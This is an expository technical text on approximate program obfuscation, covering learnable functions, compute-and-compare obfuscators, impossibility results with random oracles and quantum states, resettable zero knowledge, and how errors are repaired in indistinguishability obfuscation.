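More functions can be learned approximately than exactly. A point function outputs 1 on one secret input α of k bits and 0 on all others. Learning it exactly means finding α, which can take almost 2^k queries. Learning it approximately takes no queries, because the program that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one of the 2^k inputs.

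### Small decision trees

Decision trees are a less trivial example. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, and each result determines the next test, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. The size of the tree is its number of leaves.

A point function on 128 bits is a decision tree with 129 leaves. The tree compares the input with α bit by bit, outputting 0 at the first mismatch and 1 if every bit matches. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn all small decision trees exactly from queries. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) improves on two earlier exact learners, which need roughly 2^(2d) · log n and 2^(18d) · log n queries for trees of depth d. At depth 128, even the smaller of these exceeds 2^256 queries.

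With errors, the cost is only polynomial. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published the algorithm in 1993, and Trevisan (2004) proves the result in *Notes for Lecture 15*. Write each bit as 1 for false and −1 for true. The XOR of a set T of input bits then becomes their product, u_T(x), and every function f with values 1 and −1 is a weighted sum of such products:

f(x) = Σ_T w_T · u_T(x), where w_T = 2 · Pr[f(x) = u_T(x)] − 1 for a uniformly random x.

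For example, the AND of two bits is ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. A function of n bits can have up to 2^n weights, but a small decision tree has few large ones. A leaf at depth d contributes at most 1/2^d to each of 2^d weights, so it adds at most 1 to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is therefore at most m for a tree with m leaves.

The learner works in three steps:

1. It uses an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin to find, through queries, every T whose weight has an absolute value of at least τ = ε/(2m).
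2. It estimates each of these weights from random inputs.
3. It outputs a program that adds up the estimated terms and returns the sign of the sum.

With 100 leaves and ε = 1%, τ is 1/20,000. At most two million weights can be that large, because their sum can't exceed 100. Leaving out the smaller weights makes the program wrong on at most ε/2 of the inputs, and inaccurate estimates add at most another ε/2. The running time is polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), so the probability of failure can be negligible. Given a point function on 128 bits, the learner finds only one large weight, that of the constant term, and outputs the program that always answers 0.

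An obfuscated program of this kind can be easy to read. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a learner that outputs a decision tree no larger than the size bound set for the original. Decision trees are a standard example of a model that people can understand, yet publishing the learned tree reveals nothing that queries would not. For trees of polynomial size and moderate errors, the learner takes time n^(O(log log n)), which is slightly too long for the simulator in the strict definition. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on this algorithm.

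Other classes are approximately learnable too. Trevisan and Etesami (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 9*, cite Jeffrey Jackson's polynomial-time learner for ORs of ANDs and describe a slower one for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and Adam Klivans extended the method of Kushilevitz and Mansour to functions that are merely close to a small decision tree, as Blanc and colleagues report. Suppose a program follows a small tree on 98% of inputs and computes a PRF with a secret key on the other 2%. An obfuscator can publish a learned program that is wrong on at most 2% + ε of inputs and contains no part of the key. Robust unobfuscatable functions prevent this by making their secret affect nearly every output.

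### What a learned copy is worth

A learned copy keeps the owner's source code private, but it doesn't hide anything a customer could have worked out from oracle access. If the owner charges for each query and publishes the copy, customers can run it instead of paying.

The copy may also be wrong on the inputs that matter. A password check is a point function, and its learned copy rejects every password, including the correct one, just as the all-zero signature checker rejects valid signatures. Less extreme programs have the same problem, such as a bank's program that flags a payment when 30 yes-or-no conditions all hold. Only about one random input in a billion meets all 30, so the learner will almost certainly miss the rule, although real fraudsters may trigger it every day. The guarantee of Kushilevitz and Mansour holds for uniformly random inputs, which programs seldom receive in actual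 use.

For passwords, an exact obfuscation is possible and far more useful than one with errors. A login system can store the output of a suitable one-way function on the password and compare it with the function's output on whatever the user types. Wee constructs an obfuscator for point functions from a strong assumption about one-way functions and proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The construction is guaranteed secure only against attackers who output a single bit. Allowing errors removes the need for the assumption, but the resulting program no longer checks passwords.

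### Compute-and-compare programs

Two papers from 2017 extend exact obfuscation from password checks to a much larger class. Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, consider programs that compute any efficient function f of the input and compare the result with a target value y:

CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

In an extended version, the program outputs a secret message z when the values match. Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently achieved essentially the same result in *Lockable Obfuscation*. Both constructions rest on learning with errors (LWE), a standard assumption of lattice cryptography. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can recover a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. The errors in these equations are unrelated to wrong outputs of the obfuscated program.

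Security requires y to be unpredictable to someone who knows f and z. Goyal and colleagues choose y at random, while Wichs and Zirdelis allow any distribution in which y looks sufficiently random to efficient algorithms. The obfuscated program is then indistinguishable from one that a simulator generates from only the sizes of the program and the message.

Wichs and Zirdelis hide f in products of matrices. They first write each output bit of f as a branching program, a layered graph in which each layer reads one input bit and follows the edge labelled with its value. Every vertex has a random-looking matrix. For each layer and each bit value, the obfuscated program contains a matrix C that satisfies

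A · C ≈ S · A′

for every edge with that label, where A and A′ are the matrices at its two ends and S is a secret matrix. Multiplying the matrices C for the bits of x therefore gives a product of secret matrices times the matrix of the final vertex, plus a little noise. All output bits share the same secret matrices, and the obfuscator chooses the final matrices so that those belonging to the bits of y add up to zero. If f(x) = y, the results for all output bits add up to nearly zero. If not, the sum looks random. Someone who cannot predict y sees only final matrices that look independent. Homomorphic encryption extends the method from branching programs to all circuits.

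To people who cannot predict y, the program seems to output 0 on every input they try, so a program that always outputs 0 would be just as useful to them. Wichs and Zirdelis explain that the exact program is useful because other people may know more about y. The owner of a password can make the program output 1, but the program reveals nothing to anyone else. For example, someone could publish a program that tests whether an encrypted message contains a particular unpredictable text, with the decryption key hidden inside the program.

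The 2001 proof of Barak and colleagues uses two programs, C and D, which are both compute-and-compare programs, with targets α and β respectively. An obfuscator can hide either one alone, but the unpredictability condition fails when an attacker has both. To hide C, α must be unpredictable even to an attacker who knows the message β and holds the obfuscated D. The attacker can submit to D a program that outputs β if its input begins with 1 and zeros otherwise. D outputs 1 exactly if α begins with 1, and k such queries, one for each bit, reveal all of α.

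A program is called evasive if it outputs 0 on any input chosen in advance, except with negligible probability. Wichs and Zirdelis cite a proof that no exact VBB obfuscator can handle all evasive programs if attackers may have side information. If fixed errors are allowed, a program that always outputs 0 counts as an obfuscation of every evasive program, but it doesn't do what the original program was meant to do.

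### Functions that are neither learnable nor known to leak

Many programs that interest cryptographers are neither approximately learnable nor known to reveal their secrets through every approximate copy. One example is an ordinary PRF, such as one built from AES. If the PRF has a one-bit output, no efficient learner can write a program that agrees with it on noticeably more than half of the inputs, so an obfuscator cannot publish a learned copy. No one knows of an extractor that recovers the PRF's key from every approximate copy, either.

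The 2001 functions of Barak and colleagues are in the same position once fixed errors are allowed. An obfuscator can leave out β, but the remaining parts still depend on PRF keys that no learner can find through queries. Nobody has shown that every approximate copy must reveal those keys.

Yang and colleagues constructed PRFs which show that no method can obfuscate all PRFs, even if a small share of fixed errors is allowed. These PRFs are contrived, so they don't show whether an ordinary PRF can be obfuscated this way. No PRF can be obfuscated under a definition that lets the attacker output a whole program, even if the definition allows a small share of errors.

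Under further assumptions, PRFs also cannot be obfuscated securely against an attacker who has side information. *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) first argued that side information makes most programs of interest unlikely to be obfuscatable. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proved that if witness encryption exists, no PRF family has a VBB obfuscator that stays secure when the side information may depend on the function.

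The proof uses the same kind of puzzle as the counterexample of Branco and colleagues, but puts the ciphertext in the side information. Suppose the obfuscated program is at most a million bits long, and decrypting a random bit requires a program of at most that length that produces the PRF's outputs on 10,000 listed inputs. The attacker has such a program, but a simulator with oracle access does not. If each output has 128 bits, the list of outputs contains 1.28 million bits, and a program that short can produce it only if the list is exceptional. The PRF's list is exceptional, but the simulator cannot detect this.

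Bitansky and colleagues have a second attack, which requires iO, for side information chosen without knowledge of the particular function. The attacker receives a program, protected by iO, that takes another program as input, runs it on a fixed list of inputs, and applies a PRF with a hidden key to the results. She can feed the obfuscated program into it, but a simulator has no short program that would give the same value.

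Both theorems concern exact copies, but allowing errors does little to prevent the first attack. If a copy errs at random with probability at most one in a million on each input, it gets all 10,000 outputs right with probability at least 99%. If the errors are fixed, an obfuscator designed for a particular list could make its copy wrong on one of the listed inputs. To prevent this, the attack can use a random list and an encryption that accepts any short program that gets 90% of the outputs right. A copy that is right on 95% of all inputs will almost always pass. There is still no short program that gets 90% of a random list right, because a million bits of code and the corrections for 1,000 wrong outputs would describe the list in about 1.13 million bits, which is too few to describe a random list.

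Bitansky and colleagues prove that security against side information is equivalent to having one simulator that works for every attacker when given the attacker's code. Side information can always be written into that code, so a simulator that handles all code also handles all side information. The learned copies satisfy this stronger definition.

For ordinary PRFs, this leaves the original VBB definition, in which each attacker may need a different simulator that nobody knows how to find. Bitansky and colleagues warn that an obfuscator could meet this definition and still be broken in practice, without the break yielding an algorithm against the underlying assumptions. Nobody has found an obfuscator that meets even this weaker definition for an ordinary PRF, whether or not it is allowed a small share of errors, or proved that none exists.

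## What else has been ruled out or built with these functions?

Cryptographers have used unobfuscatable functions to show that certain extra resources, such as a shared random function or a quantum computer, do not make general VBB obfuscation possible. They have also used the functions to build proof systems that remain secure when an attacker can restart one of the parties.

### Obfuscators with a random oracle

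A random oracle is a function that everyone can query. It answers each new query with a random string and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. Nobody can build one, but cryptographers often design a scheme around a random oracle, prove it secure, and then replace the oracle with a hash function such as SHA-256.

With a random oracle R, an obfuscator can hide a password check much as a login system does, by storing R(α) for the password α and comparing it with R(x) for the input x. Canetti and colleagues cite constructions that can obfuscate every program with VBB security by using other idealised resources, such as tamper-proof hardware or an oracle that performs certain algebraic operations. They ask whether a random oracle, which has no algebraic structure, would be enough.

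Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai asked in 2004 whether an obfuscator with a random oracle could handle all ordinary programs, which make no oracle queries. The 2001 proof does not answer this question. Its extractor runs the copy on encrypted bits, and D evaluates each gate. If the copy queries the oracle during such a run, the extractor has only an encrypted query, and the oracle's answer to a ciphertext is unrelated to its answer to the plaintext. Letting D query the oracle too removes this obstacle, but Barak and colleagues thereby proved impossibility only for programs that use the oracle themselves.

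Canetti and colleagues convert any obfuscator that uses a random oracle into one that does not, but the resulting obfuscated programs give some wrong outputs.

A simple conversion would preserve exactness but not security. The new obfuscator could run the old one, answer each oracle query at random, and publish the obfuscated program with the list of queries and answers. The program would look up its queries in the list and use random answers for any that were missing. However, the list could reveal the secret. For the password check, it would consist of α and R(α), so anyone could read the password.

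Canetti and colleagues publish a different list. Let ℓ be the number of oracle queries that the old obfuscator makes, C the obfuscated program, and |C| its size, which also limits how many queries it can make in one run. For an additional error of at most δ, the new obfuscator does the following:

1. It runs the old obfuscator, makes up random answers to its ℓ queries, and keeps them in a private list.
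2. It runs C on |C| · ℓ/δ random inputs. It answers C's queries from the private list or from earlier test runs where it can, and at random otherwise. It records every query that C makes, with the answer.
3. It publishes C, the record and |C| spare random strings, but not the private list. The published program takes its oracle answers from the record. If its i-th query is missing there, it uses the i-th spare string.

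The record gives an attacker no new information, because anyone with C and the oracle can run C on random inputs and write down its queries and the answers. An attacker on the new obfuscator can therefore be turned into an attacker on the old one that first makes its own record and spare strings and then proceeds in the same way. The two attackers output 1 with exactly the same probability, so a simulator that matches one also matches the other.

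The published program can go wrong only if it makes a query that is in the private list but that no test run made. For any other query missing from the record, a new random answer works as well as the original oracle's, because C does not depend on that answer. Consider one query from the private list and one position in the run, such as C's fifth query. Let p be the probability that C makes this query at this position on a random input. The probability that it does so on a new input, but did not in any of N test runs, is

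p · (1 − p)^N ≤ 1/N.

If p is large, the query is almost certainly in the record, and if p is small, the program seldom needs the answer. There are ℓ queries and at most |C| positions, so the total probability of an error is at most |C| · ℓ/N, which equals δ when N = |C| · ℓ/δ. For a program with a million gates, an obfuscator that made 1,000 queries, and δ = 1%, this takes 10^11 test runs. That many runs would be slow in practice, but the number grows only polynomially.

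The resulting errors can be fixed errors, which occur on the same inputs in almost every copy of the program. In the password example, the test inputs almost never include the correct password α, so the record has no entry for it. The published program then compares R(α) with an unrelated spare string and rejects α. The 2001 theorem does not apply here because it concerns random errors.

The robust functions of Bitansky and Paneth complete the proof, because anyone with a copy of such a function that is right on slightly more than half of the inputs can recover its key. Suppose an obfuscator with a random oracle could handle these functions with an average error of 1/2 − ε. With δ = ε/2, the conversion would produce an obfuscator that needs no oracle and has an error of at most 1/2 − ε/2, which the robust theorem rules out. So if trapdoor permutations exist, a random oracle does not make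 general VBB obfuscation possible, even if the obfuscated programs may be wrong on almost half of the inputs. Canetti and colleagues extend the result to a random permutation that everyone can compute in both directions.

Their proof follows the same plan as a well-known 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich, who showed that a random oracle does not let two parties agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing time. Both proofs first remove the oracle, then use the fact that the task is impossible without one.

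### Zero-knowledge proofs and resetting attacks

In *Two papers on Obfuscation, Non-Black-Box Simulation, and Resettable Cryptography*, Oded Goldreich notes that people usually see the impossibility of obfuscation as bad news, and recommends two papers by Bitansky and Paneth that put it to use. Both concern zero-knowledge protocols, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true (for example, that a puzzle has a solution) without revealing anything else. The protocol must be sound, meaning a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. It must also have a simulator that, given the verifier's code but not the solution, produces conversations that look like real ones, so the verifier learns nothing from a real conversation that it could not have produced by itself.

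Soundness can fail if the prover can reset the verifier. Suppose the verifier runs on a smart card that cannot generate new random bits. A cheating prover can cut the power, restart the card with the same random bits, and try different messages until she finds some that work. On a virtual machine, she can do the same by restoring a snapshot. A protocol that remains sound under such attacks is called resettably sound.

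Resettable soundness conflicts with the usual way of proving zero knowledge. Most simulators run the verifier, rewind it and try other messages, which a resetting prover can also do. If this is enough to complete a convincing conversation without a solution, the prover can use the same method to cheat. Except for statements that are easy to decide, the simulator of a resettably sound protocol must therefore extract something from the verifier's code that it couldn't get by running the verifier.

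Barak introduced the first simulation technique of this kind in 2001. It relies on collision-resistant hash functions and on complicated machinery for proving statements about very long computations. Bitansky and Paneth use unobfuscatable functions instead, since these have a key that leaks from code but not from queries. In outline, their protocol has three steps:

1. The verifier picks a random key k for an unobfuscatable function f_k and sends a commitment to k.
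2. The two parties evaluate the function together. The prover supplies an input x and learns f_k(x), while the verifier does not learn x. An honest prover has no use for the result and submits only zeros.
3. The prover proves that either the statement is true or she knows k, without revealing which.

A cheating prover can reset the verifier and repeat step 2 with as many inputs as she likes, but this gives her only oracle access to f_k. She cannot find k that way, so she can complete step 3 only if the statement is true. The verifier computes its random bits by applying a PRF to the messages so far, so that resets reveal nothing more. If the prover changes a message after a reset, the verifier continues with different random bits.

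The simulator uses the verifier's code to write a program that computes f_k on any input x by carrying out step 2 with the verifier. Since the verifier can deviate only by refusing to answer, and does so about equally often on every input, the program repeats the step until it gets an answer. The simulator then runs the extractor on this program to obtain k, and uses k to complete step 3.

The program may still fail on a few inputs. In the full protocol, the prover encrypts x with a key that she commits to at the start, and the simulator has to build this key into its program. Suppose the encryption XORs x with the key. A verifier that refuses whenever the ciphertext is all zeros then refuses exactly when x equals the key, even though it does not know the key. An input chosen independently of the key is very unlikely to cause a refusal. But the extractor for exact copies derives its queries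 from the program's code, which contains the key, so it might submit the key itself. Bitansky and Paneth therefore use the functions that Barak and colleagues designed to withstand random errors, because the extractor for those functions makes queries that are almost independent of the code.

The simulator also has to be fast enough on average. Suppose the verifier answers in step 2 with probability ε. The program then needs about n/ε repetitions to be almost sure of an answer, where n is the key length, and the extractor takes time proportional to the square of that number. The simulator needs the extractor only if the verifier has answered in the simulated conversation, so the average time is about

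ε · (n/ε)² = n²/ε,

which is too long if ε is negligible. Bitansky and Paneth solve this by having the parties carry out step 2 twice. If the verifier answers both times with probability ε, it answers with probability at least √ε in one of the two rounds. The simulator builds its program from that round, and the average time falls to about ε · (n/√ε)² = n².

This first protocol assumes oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of two messages without the sender learning which. In their second paper, Bitansky and Paneth used robust unobfuscatable functions to weaken the assumption to one-way functions, and also reduced the number of rounds. In *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge* (2021), Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli mention another protocol based on one-way functions, published by Chung, Pass and Seth in 2013, and a four-round protocol from 2014.

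### From zero knowledge back to unobfuscatable functions

The converse also holds. Bitansky and Paneth show how to turn any resettably sound zero-knowledge protocol into a family of functions that cannot be obfuscated. Their 2012 sketch of the construction starts from a one-way function g and a protocol in which anyone who convinces the verifier must know a solution. The key of the new function consists of a random string x, random bits r for the verifier, and a secret bit b. The function answers three kinds of queries:

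- On a special input, it returns y = g(x).
- Given the first few messages of a prover who claims that y is an output of g, it returns the verifier's next message, computed with the random bits r.
- Given all the prover's messages, it returns b if they convince the verifier, and ⊥ otherwise.

Someone with only oracle access is in the same position as a resetting prover. To learn b, she has to convince the verifier, which requires knowing a string that g maps to y, so she would have to be able to invert g. Someone with the function's code also has the verifier's code and can run the zero-knowledge simulator on it. The simulator produces a convincing conversation without being given x, and she can submit the prover's messages from that conversation to the function to get b.

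The code of an exact copy therefore reveals b, but the code of a copy with fixed errors may not. Random messages almost never convince the verifier, since otherwise a few random queries would reveal b. So an obfuscator can replace b with ⊥ and change the output on only a negligible share of inputs, just as it could leave β out of the 2001 functions.

### Can a quantum state hide a program?

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a state usually changes it. Alagic and Fefferman (2016), in *On quantum obfuscation*, considered whether an obfuscator could use this to hide a program in a quantum state. The user would run a public procedure, called the interpreter, on the state and an input to get the program's output. They proved that such obfuscation is impossible if attackers can obtain more than one obfuscated state, assuming that one-way functions secure against quantum computers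 exist. This also rules out obfuscators that output the description of a quantum circuit, since anyone can copy a description. They left open whether a single state that cannot be copied could hide a program.

The 2001 attack runs into two difficulties with a single state. The attacker has to run the interpreter on encrypted data, but the interpreter uses quantum operations, which D cannot evaluate. She also has to query the program many times, and the first query might destroy the state.

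Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues overcame both difficulties in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020), assuming that learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers. They used quantum homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to run a quantum computation on encrypted data. They also showed how to query a state without destroying it. The attacker runs the interpreter without measuring anything, copies the output, then runs the interpreter backwards to restore the state. Copying leaves the state almost undisturbed because a classical program has one definite output for each input. If the output state is within a distance ε of the correct one, the attacker ends up within 2√ε of having both the original state and the correct output. Distance here ranges from 0, for identical states, to 1, for states that a measurement can tell apart with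 certainty.

The function in their proof has three parts:

- The first returns an encryption of α and an obfuscated compute-and-compare program that tests whether a ciphertext decrypts to β.
- The second returns the public key of the encryption scheme, one piece at a time.
- The third outputs β on input α and zeros on all other inputs. In a second version of the function, it always outputs zeros.

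The attacker collects the outputs of the first two parts, restoring the state after each query. She then encrypts the state and runs the interpreter under encryption to evaluate the third part on the encrypted α. This may destroy the state, but she does not need it again. The result is an encryption of β in one version and of zeros in the other. She distinguishes the two with the compute-and-compare program, which the proof hides using one of the few successful kinds of obfuscation.

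The function returns the public key in pieces to avoid a circular dependency. A more complex interpreter needs a longer key. If the circuit contained the whole key, it would grow with the key, and a larger circuit might need a more complex interpreter. The circuit can instead compute each piece on request, so its size does not depend on the key's length.

A simulator with oracle access can query many inputs at once in a quantum superposition, which speeds up the search for α, but it would still need far too many queries. If k = 128 and the encryption reveals nothing about α, then after a billion such queries the simulator's probability of outputting 1 differs between the two versions by at most about 10^−10.

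### How much error the quantum results allow

Alagic and colleagues give an explicit error bound for a variant in which the obfuscator has to hide only the third part. The attacker receives the encrypted α, the public key and the compute-and-compare program as side information, so she needs to use the state only once. Let ε_f be the largest probability of a wrong output on any single input, and let ε_s be the largest difference that the security definition allows between attacker and simulator. The obfuscator cannot exist if

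ε_f + ε_s ≤ 1/2 − 1/p(k)

for some polynomial p. The attacker outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − ε_f in the version with β and at most ε_f in the version with only zeros, so the two probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε_f. The simulator's probability is almost the same in both versions. It can therefore match the attacker in both only if 2ε_s is at least about 1 − 2ε_f. For example, if the state gives a wrong output 30% of the time, the attacker's two probabilities still differ by 40 percentage points, so the simulator is off by about 20 points or more in at least one version.

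Without side information, the attacker has to query the state repeatedly, and the disturbances add up. Alagic and colleagues state that this version of the theorem also allows non-negligible errors but do not say how large, though their bound on the disturbance gives an idea. If the attacker makes 1,000 queries and ε is 2.5 in a billion, each query adds at most 0.0001 to the distance from the original state, for a total of at most 0.1.

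Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, independently proved that quantum states cannot hide all classical programs. Their attacker learns more, recovering a complete classical program from the state. They were studying whether a vendor could lease software as a quantum state, so that a customer who returned the state could no longer run the program. This is impossible for the functions they construct. The customer can recover the classical program, restore the state and return it, then use the program to make a new state that works just as well. The same functions also rule out a general method of quantum copy protection. Under strong assumptions, Ananth and La Placa construct a secure leasing scheme for some compute-and-compare programs, including password checks. Their impossibility proof requires the quantum program to be right on every input except with negligible probability.

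Bitansky and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021 using zero knowledge. They construct a protocol that remains sound against a prover who can reset the verifier and query it in superposition. They show that any such protocol, together with one-way functions secure against quantum computers, yields classical functions that cannot be obfuscated, even as quantum states. To extract the secret, they run the zero-knowledge simulator on a verifier built from the state. The simulator has to query this verifier repeatedly, so the extraction works only if the state computes the function perfectly or almost perfectly.

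| Result | Assumptions | Error allowed on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Alagic and colleagues, with side information | LWE is hard for quantum computers | Just under 1/2, minus the permitted security error |
| Alagic and colleagues, without side information | LWE is hard for quantum computers | Not negligible, but no figure given |
| Ananth and La Placa | The same, plus circular security of the homomorphic scheme | Negligible |
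| Bitansky and colleagues | LWE is hard for quantum computers, and quantum homomorphic encryption exists | Almost none |

None of these theorems covers a quantum program that is always wrong on a small share of inputs. An obfuscator allowed such errors can defeat the attack of Alagic and colleagues by making the third part output zeros on every input, which changes the output only on α and makes the two versions of the function identical. Ruling out such obfuscators would require functions that are robust against quantum programs, as those of Bitansky and Paneth are against classical ones.

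*Classical Obfuscation of Quantum Circuits via Publicly-Verifiable QFHE* (2025) gives a classical algorithm for obfuscating quantum circuits. Alagic and Fefferman had already proved unconditionally that no classical algorithm can obfuscate all quantum circuits with VBB security. A classical obfuscator for quantum circuits must therefore have weaker security, handle only some circuits, or rely on an idealised oracle.

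## Does approximation change what weaker kinds of obfuscation can do?

General-purpose VBB obfuscation is impossible with or without errors. The proof by Barak and colleagues does not rule out indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), the weaker goal they proposed in the same paper, and cryptographers have since built it under plausible assumptions. Anyone who has an approximate iO scheme can turn it into an exact one, so allowing errors on some inputs makes iO little easier to build.

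### What iO promises

Like a VBB obfuscator, an iO obfuscator O has to produce exact copies that are at most polynomially larger than the original. Its security condition concerns any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size that compute the same function. For every efficient attacker A,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ μ(|C₁|),

where μ is negligible. The attacker may know both circuits, but she can't tell which of them the obfuscator started from.

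The existence of unobfuscatable functions does not contradict this definition. If C₁ and C₂ compute the same unobfuscatable function, the extractor gets the same key from any copy of either, so O(C₁) and O(C₂) can both reveal the key and still be indistinguishable. The 2001 attack distinguishes the pair (C, D) from the pair (Z, D), but the two pairs compute different functions, so iO does not require their obfuscations to be indistinguishable.

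An obfuscator with unlimited time can easily achieve iO by finding the smallest circuit that computes the same function as its input, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several. Equivalent circuits all give the same result, so no attacker can tell which one was obfuscated. If P = NP, this search is efficient, so a proof that efficient iO is impossible would also prove P ≠ NP.

The smallest circuit might reveal what its owner wanted to hide, so it is not obvious what iO protects. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gives a more intuitive definition. An obfuscator O is best-possible if anyone who can efficiently compute something from O(C₁) could also compute it from any other circuit C₂ of the same size and function. For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. Someone who holds C₂ can compute O(C₂), which iO security makes as useful as O(C₁).

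A login program might compare the user's input with a password α written in its code. An equivalent program could store only the output of a one-to-one one-way function on α. If the owner pads the first program to the size of the second and applies iO, the result hides α at least as well as the second program does, even though the obfuscator is never given the second program.

A best-possible obfuscation can still fail to hide a program's secrets. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider ordered binary decision diagrams, which are branching programs that read the input bits in a fixed order. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm finds it. That diagram is therefore a perfect best-possible obfuscation among ordered binary decision diagrams. But if the function checks a password, anyone can read the password from the diagram.

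### Repairing random errors

Random errors are easy to correct. In *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, Komargodski, Moran and colleagues obfuscate a circuit n² times, where n is the number of input bits, and take a majority vote of the copies' outputs. They do this for negligible error rates, but the method also works for larger ones. With a random error rate of 1% and 100 copies, the vote is wrong on a given input with probability below 10^−70. There are about 3.4 · 10^38 inputs of 128 bits, so the probability that the combined program is wrong on any of them is below 10^−31.

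Publishing many obfuscated copies of a circuit is safe under iO. If an attacker could tell 100 obfuscations of C₁ from 100 obfuscations of C₂, then replacing the copies one at a time would noticeably change her behaviour at some step. The collections before and after that step differ in only one copy. She knows both circuits, so she could make the other 99 copies herself and tell a single obfuscation of C₁ from one of C₂, which iO rules out. This argument fails for VBB security, because a simulator with only oracle access has no circuit from which to make the other copies.

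### Repairing fixed errors

A majority vote does not correct fixed errors, so Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, hide the input from the program. They use secure function evaluation, a protocol between a user with an input x and an owner with a circuit C. The user encrypts x before sending it, so the owner does not learn x. The owner's reply lets the user compute C(x) but reveals nothing else about C.

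The obfuscator applies this as follows:

1. It writes a circuit G that takes the user's encrypted message and computes the owner's reply, with a PRF supplying the random bits.
2. It runs the approximate iO scheme on G in place of C and publishes the result, G′.
3. To evaluate C on x, the user encrypts x, runs G′ on the ciphertext and decodes the reply.

If G′ is right on 51% of encryptions of the all-zero input, it must be right on about 51% of encryptions of every other input x. If it did noticeably worse on some x, anyone with G could tell encryptions of x from encryptions of zeros by checking whether G′ and G agree, which would break the encryption. To make G′ fail on one particular x, an obfuscator would have to recognise x inside a ciphertext whose key the user picks later.

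The errors were fixed for C but are now random, since each x fails with probability about 49% over the obfuscation and the encryption. A majority vote can therefore remove them. With a million independent copies, each with its own built-in random bits for the encryption, the probability that the vote is wrong on even one 128-bit input is below 10^−48. Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan's result covers any agreement noticeably above one half under suitable distributions that can be sampled efficiently, and it yields an exact copy except with negligible probability over the obfuscator's coin tosses. Combined with the conversion of Canetti and colleagues, which removes a random oracle but introduces some errors, it turns iO with a random oracle into exact iO without one.

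This result requires a stronger security assumption. Even if C₁ and C₂ are equivalent, the owner's replies for them can be different strings, so the two versions of G are not equivalent circuits and iO does not directly apply. The proof has to replace the replies for C₁ with those for C₂, one possible message at a time. For messages of 1,000 bits, this takes 2^1000 steps, and the attacker's advantage at each step must be much smaller than 1/2^1000. The approximate iO scheme therefore needs subexponential security, which means that an attacker's advantage stays below 2^(−n^c) for some constant c > 0. Secure function evaluation needs the same level of security, from either the lattice assumption LWE or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption about certain algebraic groups.

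*Robust Transforming Combiners from Indistinguishability Obfuscation to Functional Encryption* (Ananth, Jain and Sahai, 2017) reduced the requirements to ordinary polynomial security and one-way functions. It replaces secure function evaluation with functional encryption, in which a key for a circuit C lets its holder compute C(x) from an encryption of x but reveals nothing else about x. The obfuscator puts the key for C into a decryption program, obfuscates that program, and publishes the master key so that users can encrypt their inputs.

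This design has two weaknesses. The program decrypts C(x), so it could return no answer whenever C(x) = 1. The user therefore supplies a random mask with her input, and the program outputs only the masked value. A user with the master key could also submit malformed ciphertexts to learn more than C(x), so the program requires a zero-knowledge proof that each ciphertext is well formed. One-way functions are enough to build both the encryption and the proofs. The output for a valid ciphertext depends only on C(x) and the mask, so equivalent circuits give equivalent programs, and the security proof does not have to go through all possible messages.

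The remaining assumption, that one-way functions exist, adds very little, because Komargodski and colleagues proved that iO with rare errors implies one-way functions unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every NP problem for infinitely many input lengths.

For a still weaker kind of obfuscation, the repair can remove even the negligible chance of error. Asharov and colleagues study obfuscators that may take as long as writing out the full table of outputs, but must produce a program somewhat smaller than that table. This is feasible only for short inputs, which rules out the methods that encrypt the input. Their construction instead uses error-correcting codes and proofs of correctness, and reaches exactness from any agreement noticeably above one half, assuming LWE and non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs. The obfuscator has time to test its result on every input, and if it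 finds an error, it publishes the original circuit unprotected. This happens so rarely that it hardly affects security. For ordinary iO, eliminating the negligible chance of error requires additional assumptions about replacing random bits with computed ones.

Allowing errors thus doesn't change what VBB and iO can achieve in general, because in both cases whoever runs the program can disguise the inputs she cares about. With VBB, an attacker does this to extract a key from an inaccurate copy of an unobfuscatable function, so general VBB obfuscation remains impossible even with errors. With iO, an honest user does it to get correct answers from an inaccurate program, so making the program exact requires little beyond making it larger.

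### Security against unlimited attackers

Statistically secure iO would protect a program even from attackers with unlimited computing time. It requires the statistical distance between O(C₁) and O(C₂) to be negligible. This distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest advantage any test can achieve in telling the two obfuscated programs apart.

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that efficient exact obfuscators of this kind are very unlikely to exist, even for 3-CNF formulas. Such a formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of up to three variables or negated variables. Deciding whether some input satisfies the formula is as hard as any NP problem. Let φ be a 3-CNF formula and ψ one of the same size that is always false. If φ is satisfiable, it differs from ψ on some input, so no obfuscation of φ can equal an obfuscation of ψ. If φ is unsatisfiable, the two formulas are equivalent and their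 obfuscations have almost the same distribution.

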